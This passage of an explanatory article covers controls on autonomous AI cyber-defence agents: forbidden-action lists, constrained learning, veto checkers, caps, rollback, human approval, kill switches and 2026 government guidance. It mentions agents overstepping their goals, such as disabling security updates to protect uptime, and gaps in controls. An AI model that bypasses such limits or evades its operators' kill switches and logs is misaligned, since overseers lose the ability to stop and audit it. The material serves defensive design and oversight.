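A later stage of the same outage is closer to what a defence agent might do. AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among servers, test those servers and stop using any that fail. Because of delays elsewhere in the network, some healthy servers failed the tests. The system removed them, put them back when they passed and then removed them again. This extra work slowed the testing, so the system took even more capacity out of service. Engineers stopped the connection errors by switching off the automatic failover.

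Facebook's outage in October 2021 is a clear example of operators being locked out. A maintenance command disconnected the company's data centres from one another. Facebook had programmed its DNS servers to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach the data centres, so they withdrew, and the whole service went offline. According to the company, its engineers could not connect remotely, many of their internal tools had stopped working, and security measures at the data centres slowed the staff sent to fix the equipment.

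These cases show that a fault in one component can spread widely, even at companies with thousands of engineers. They can't be used to estimate how often automatic control fails, because companies rarely publish reports about the many times it worked.

### Forbidden actions

The simplest limit is a list of actions the agent may never take. Suppose the agent's policy gives isolating the login server a probability of 0.5, restoring it 0.3 and waiting 0.2. If isolation is on the list, the software sets its probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Operators should also enforce the list outside the agent by denying its account permission to isolate the server, so that an intruder who took over the account couldn't do it either.

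Forbidding a list of orders guarantees only that the agent never gives those orders, so the list's author has to foresee every other route to the same harm. An agent that may not isolate the payroll server could still make it useless by isolating the login server. Similarly, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand).

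A list also judges each action separately. Isolating one of two login servers may be harmless, but isolating both would lock everyone out.

### Constrained learning

Constrained learning gives the agent a budget for harm. As well as the reward r, the agent receives a separate cost c at each step, such as the hours of work lost while hosts are offline. The training algorithm then looks for the policy that solves this problem:

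maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many episodes and d is the limit. The network's owner can ask for "at most seven lost hours per attack" without deciding how many points an hour is worth, which avoids one common source of reward errors.

A common training method finds that price automatically. It subtracts λ (lambda) points for each unit of cost and adjusts λ after every round:

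λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost − d))

The number η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose d is 7 hours, η is 0.5, λ starts at 5 and there are only two possible policies:

| Policy | Damage prevented | Hours lost | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
| Aggressive | 100 | 12 | 40 | 10 |

At first the aggressive policy scores higher. It loses five hours more than the limit, so λ rises to 7.5. The cautious policy now scores higher, but it loses five hours less than the limit, so λ falls back to 5 and the cycle repeats. The best solution is to use each policy half the time, which on average loses seven hours and prevents 70 points of damage.

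That solution meets the limit on the average, but every second attack still results in a 12-hour loss. An owner who could not tolerate such a loss would also need a limit on individual episodes.

The guarantee also covers only the costs in the simulator. False alarms were more than three times as common on KTH's range as in training, so a policy that used its whole budget in the simulator would probably have exceeded it on the range. The agent may break the limit repeatedly while it is learning. Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, restricts how far each update can exceed the limit but does not rule out violations.

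### A checker with a veto

A separate program, which researchers often call a shield, can check each order just before the network carries it out and refuse any that would break a rule. Unlike a fixed list, a shield can take the current state of the network into account. It could allow the agent to isolate either login server but not both, or refuse any order that would cut the operators' last connection.

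The checker stops a badly trained agent's forbidden orders if the rules are right, the checker works properly and its information is up to date, but any of these conditions can fail. A bug in Facebook's command-auditing tool kept it from blocking the command that disconnected the data centres. The slow program at AWS checked its plan, but the result was out of date by the time the program acted. Rules can also be wrong. The safety filter that Jamshidi and colleagues built for denial-of-service attacks could block rate limiting just when the flood was heaviest. Refusing a defender's order can itself be dangerous, because it may leave an intruder connected.

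ASD's ACSC suggests having a second agent check new tasks against policy. If the second agent missed one bad order in ten, the nine mistaken isolations in the 37-host example would fall to about one. But if both agents relied on the same false alerts, the second might approve all nine.

### Caps and rollback

A cap limits the total damage without any need to evaluate individual orders. If the agent can keep no more than three hosts offline at once, it cannot disconnect the whole network even if every alert is false. After its outage, AWS announced a similar limit on how much capacity a load balancer could remove when servers failed their tests.

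A simple cap on how many hosts an agent can take offline counts three laptops the same as three login servers, so the operator should give important machines more weight. Agents on the same network also need to share a cap, because five agents with a limit of three each could take 15 hosts offline.

A cap of three isolations without human approval also restricts the defence. If an attacker holds 12 hosts, the agent has to ask a person before isolating the other nine. An attacker who knew the limit could provoke three needless isolations before breaking into a fourth machine.

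Rollback means returning the network to an earlier state. Isolation is easy to reverse if the software has saved the old settings and can still reach the equipment. A wiped computer can be restored only if there is a good backup, and rollback cannot recover the working time staff have lost. Rollback can also fail when the fault has damaged the automation, as at AWS, where the system could not apply any new plan after deleting the one in use.

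A safer design makes each restriction expire unless someone renews it. Juniper's routers have long offered human engineers a similar safeguard, which reverses a change after ten minutes by default unless the engineer confirms it. If a change locks the engineer out, the router therefore undoes it automatically.

If the nine mistaken isolations happen at random times during the two hours and nobody reverses them, the hosts lose about nine hours of network access in total over that period. If each isolation expires after 15 minutes, they lose just over two hours. But expiry also reconnects a compromised host after 15 minutes, unless someone has confirmed the intrusion by then.

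### How much should a person approve?

*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in August on interim advice from the UK's NCSC. *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* (Turner) describes the three levels of human involvement that the advice distinguishes. The delays in the table are rough estimates for network defence.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Delay added |
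|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each action beforehand | Minutes to an hour or more |
| Human on the loop | Monitors the agent and can intervene | None, or a short fixed period for a veto |
| Human out of the loop | Nothing during the incident | None |

The main argument against approving every action is that the approval may come too late. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes attackers whose AI tools can go from a first foothold to data theft in minutes. It quotes Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, who points out that an alert can arrive within seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. An intruder who takes over another host every five minutes would take over 12 in that hour.

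Approval can also become a formality. If the agent in the 37-host example were wrong 3% of the time, it would request about 266 needless isolations in two hours, or one every 27 seconds. Nobody could investigate them that quickly, and a person who approved every request would delay the response without making it safer.

Neither problem means that the agent should be free to do anything. Suppose a quarter of its alerts are genuine, a real intruder does 1 point of damage per minute, and the person always makes the right decision in the end. Isolating an office computer costs 0.1 points per minute, isolating a factory controller costs 1 point per minute, and needlessly wiping a computer costs 20 points. These are the expected losses while waiting for the decision:

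| Approach | Decision after 10 minutes | Decision after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before acting | 2.5 | 15 |
| Isolate an office computer, then ask | 1 | 6 |
| Isolate a factory controller, then ask | 10 | 60 |
| Wipe an office computer, then ask | 15 | 15 |

For the office computer, isolating first is better however long the person takes to answer, because isolation loses 0.1 points per minute and the expected damage is 0.25 points per minute. For the factory controller, asking first is always better on these numbers, although an intruder there might do much more than 1 point of damage per minute. Wiping first makes sense only if the answer would take more than an hour. The agent's authority should therefore depend on the action and the machine, and slow approval alone does not justify letting it wipe disks.

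CSET similarly proposes a scale of autonomy like the one for self-driving vehicles. The level would depend on how complex the action is and how much harm a mistake would do, and it could also change with the threat. CSET also suggests slowing the network down during an attack to give human defenders time to keep up, though this would inconvenience everyone.

People can also approve actions in advance. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) tells organisations to name staff who can carry out preapproved, tested containment actions during an incident. The guidance is about human staff, but an operator could also preapprove actions for an agent, such as isolating office computers for 15 minutes at a time.

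The speed argument also has limits. Zorz reports that the new attack tools currently trade stealth for speed, and CISA recommends watching for the bursts of activity they cause. An agent could reasonably act alone on such strong evidence and still ask a human about a single odd login. Roth's own solution is "defensive minimalism" rather than autonomous defence. This means removing every service that people do not need, so that attackers have less to reach.

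### The six requirements and Project Griffin

CSET and the Turing Institute interviewed 23 experts and drew up six requirements for a trustworthy system. The last column lists an obstacle to meeting each one.

| Requirement | What the system must do | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | Cope with changes in the threat | Most policies are fixed after training |
| Auditability | Record its decisions, actions and reasons for later review | A small neural network cannot explain its choices |
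| Directability | Let operators redirect or stop it | The stop order may have to cross the network the agent controls |
| Observability | Give operators an accurate, current picture | Operators may see the same false alerts as the agent |
| Security | Resist theft, leaks and tampering | An agent on the machine it defends is easy to copy |
| Transferability | Work on networks unlike those in training | Performance often drops when conditions change |

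The list includes sensible questions to ask a supplier but no minimum standards for the answers. CSET leaves those to policymakers, who would set higher targets for capability and trustworthiness for agents allowed to make riskier decisions.

The US Army has turned some of these ideas into product requirements for Project Griffin, a pilot programme described in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. The Army asked companies to submit proposals by 27 August 2026. The agents would take in data from the Army's network sensors and respond through existing security tools, with commands covering seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. The Army wants to move from responding at "human speed" to "machine speed", at first with a human operator and perhaps later without one.

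The Army requires these controls:

- Administrators can set and adjust the confidence an agent needs before each level of response.
- A "master kill switch" stops pending autonomous actions at the higher levels within seconds.
- An undo function reverses the commands that agents have given.
- The system keeps a complete, automatic record of every action.

These requirements are good, but each has a gap. The kill switch stops pending actions, but the agent may already have disconnected a critical server. Undoing a firewall block is simple, but removing a patch can reopen the vulnerability it fixed. Confidence thresholds are useful only if the agent's confidence is accurate. If it is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, a threshold of 95% lets through four times as many mistakes as the administrator expects.

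Project Griffin is a request for technology, so it is not evidence that such controls work. The concern about token costs (the price of processing text) suggests that the Army expects to use language models rather than small policies trained by reinforcement learning. For now, its agents have little authority. DefenseScoop reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, said at the same conference that "we have not turned any agents loose" and that humans were still responsible for all risk.

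### Government guidance in 2026

The Five Eyes guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is stricter than the Army's plans. It tells organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. A person must approve high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, before the agent takes them. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions are high-impact. An organisation that followed this advice could let an agent sort alerts, but probably could not let it take a busy server offline without approval.

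The guidance is mainly about agents built on language models, and parts of it, such as the advice on malicious instructions hidden in text, do not apply to a small policy that receives 52 bits. The advice on authority applies to both, because a server is equally unavailable whichever kind of agent disconnected it.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. This is sensible for an agent that pays invoices but fits network defence badly, because a defence agent is uncertain most of the time and stopping may give the attacker another hour. Imposing a temporary, easily reversible restriction would often be a better default.

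The NCSC's interim advice on agents that go wrong is that operators should set "red lines" an agent must not cross, protect its logs from alteration and always be able to "pull the plug". Turner notes that pulling the plug may mean quickly cutting the agent's network access as well as stopping its program. The NCSC also suggests running early trials during office hours, when more people are available to supervise, before letting agents work at night. In network defence, though, an agent would be most useful at night and at weekends.

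In September, the NCSC published *One does not simply defend agentically*, in which Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, addressed defence specifically. Martin (2026) summarises the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when an attack works, and a failed attempt may do it little harm. Defence often has no clear sign of success, and a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was supposed to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He adds that some company directors would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence.

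Chismon suggests judging each use of automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one office laptop for 15 minutes would be low-risk by most of these measures, while changing the firewall for a whole hospital would be high-risk by nearly all of them. These factors seem more useful than requiring people to approve every action, which is hard to do when attacks take minutes. But the NCSC, which is itself building Cyber Shield, says that nobody has yet made autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy. It advises organisations to start with low-risk work such as summarising threat reports and to keep improving their ordinary security.

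In October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CISA and the National Security Agency also published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents in which AI agents get out of control, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

### Liability

If an agent disconnects a hospital's booking system because of a forged alert, the attacker is to blame but may never be found. The hospital could blame the supplier for a policy that was easy to fool, and the supplier could reply that the hospital set the confidence threshold too low or switched off the cap. CSET expects such cases to be legally complicated but sees no immediate need for new regulation, because similar disputes already arise over conventional security products and the people who run them.

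One of those disputes is over an automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. Delta Air Lines sued, putting its losses at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited how much it could owe. Buyers of defence agents will probably face similar terms, so they should find out before installation who pays for a mistaken shutdown.

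The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to settle legal responsibility in their own policies. In a summary of the guidance republished by New Business, the NCSC says that people remain accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access they gave it, its safeguards and the consequences. It also wants organisations to decide who can stop the agent before connecting it to a real system. Such a policy establishes who is responsible for the agent within the organisation, but it does not bind the supplier or a customer who has lost money. In a dispute with either, the agent's log may be the best evidence of what happened, which is another reason to store it where the agent cannot change it.
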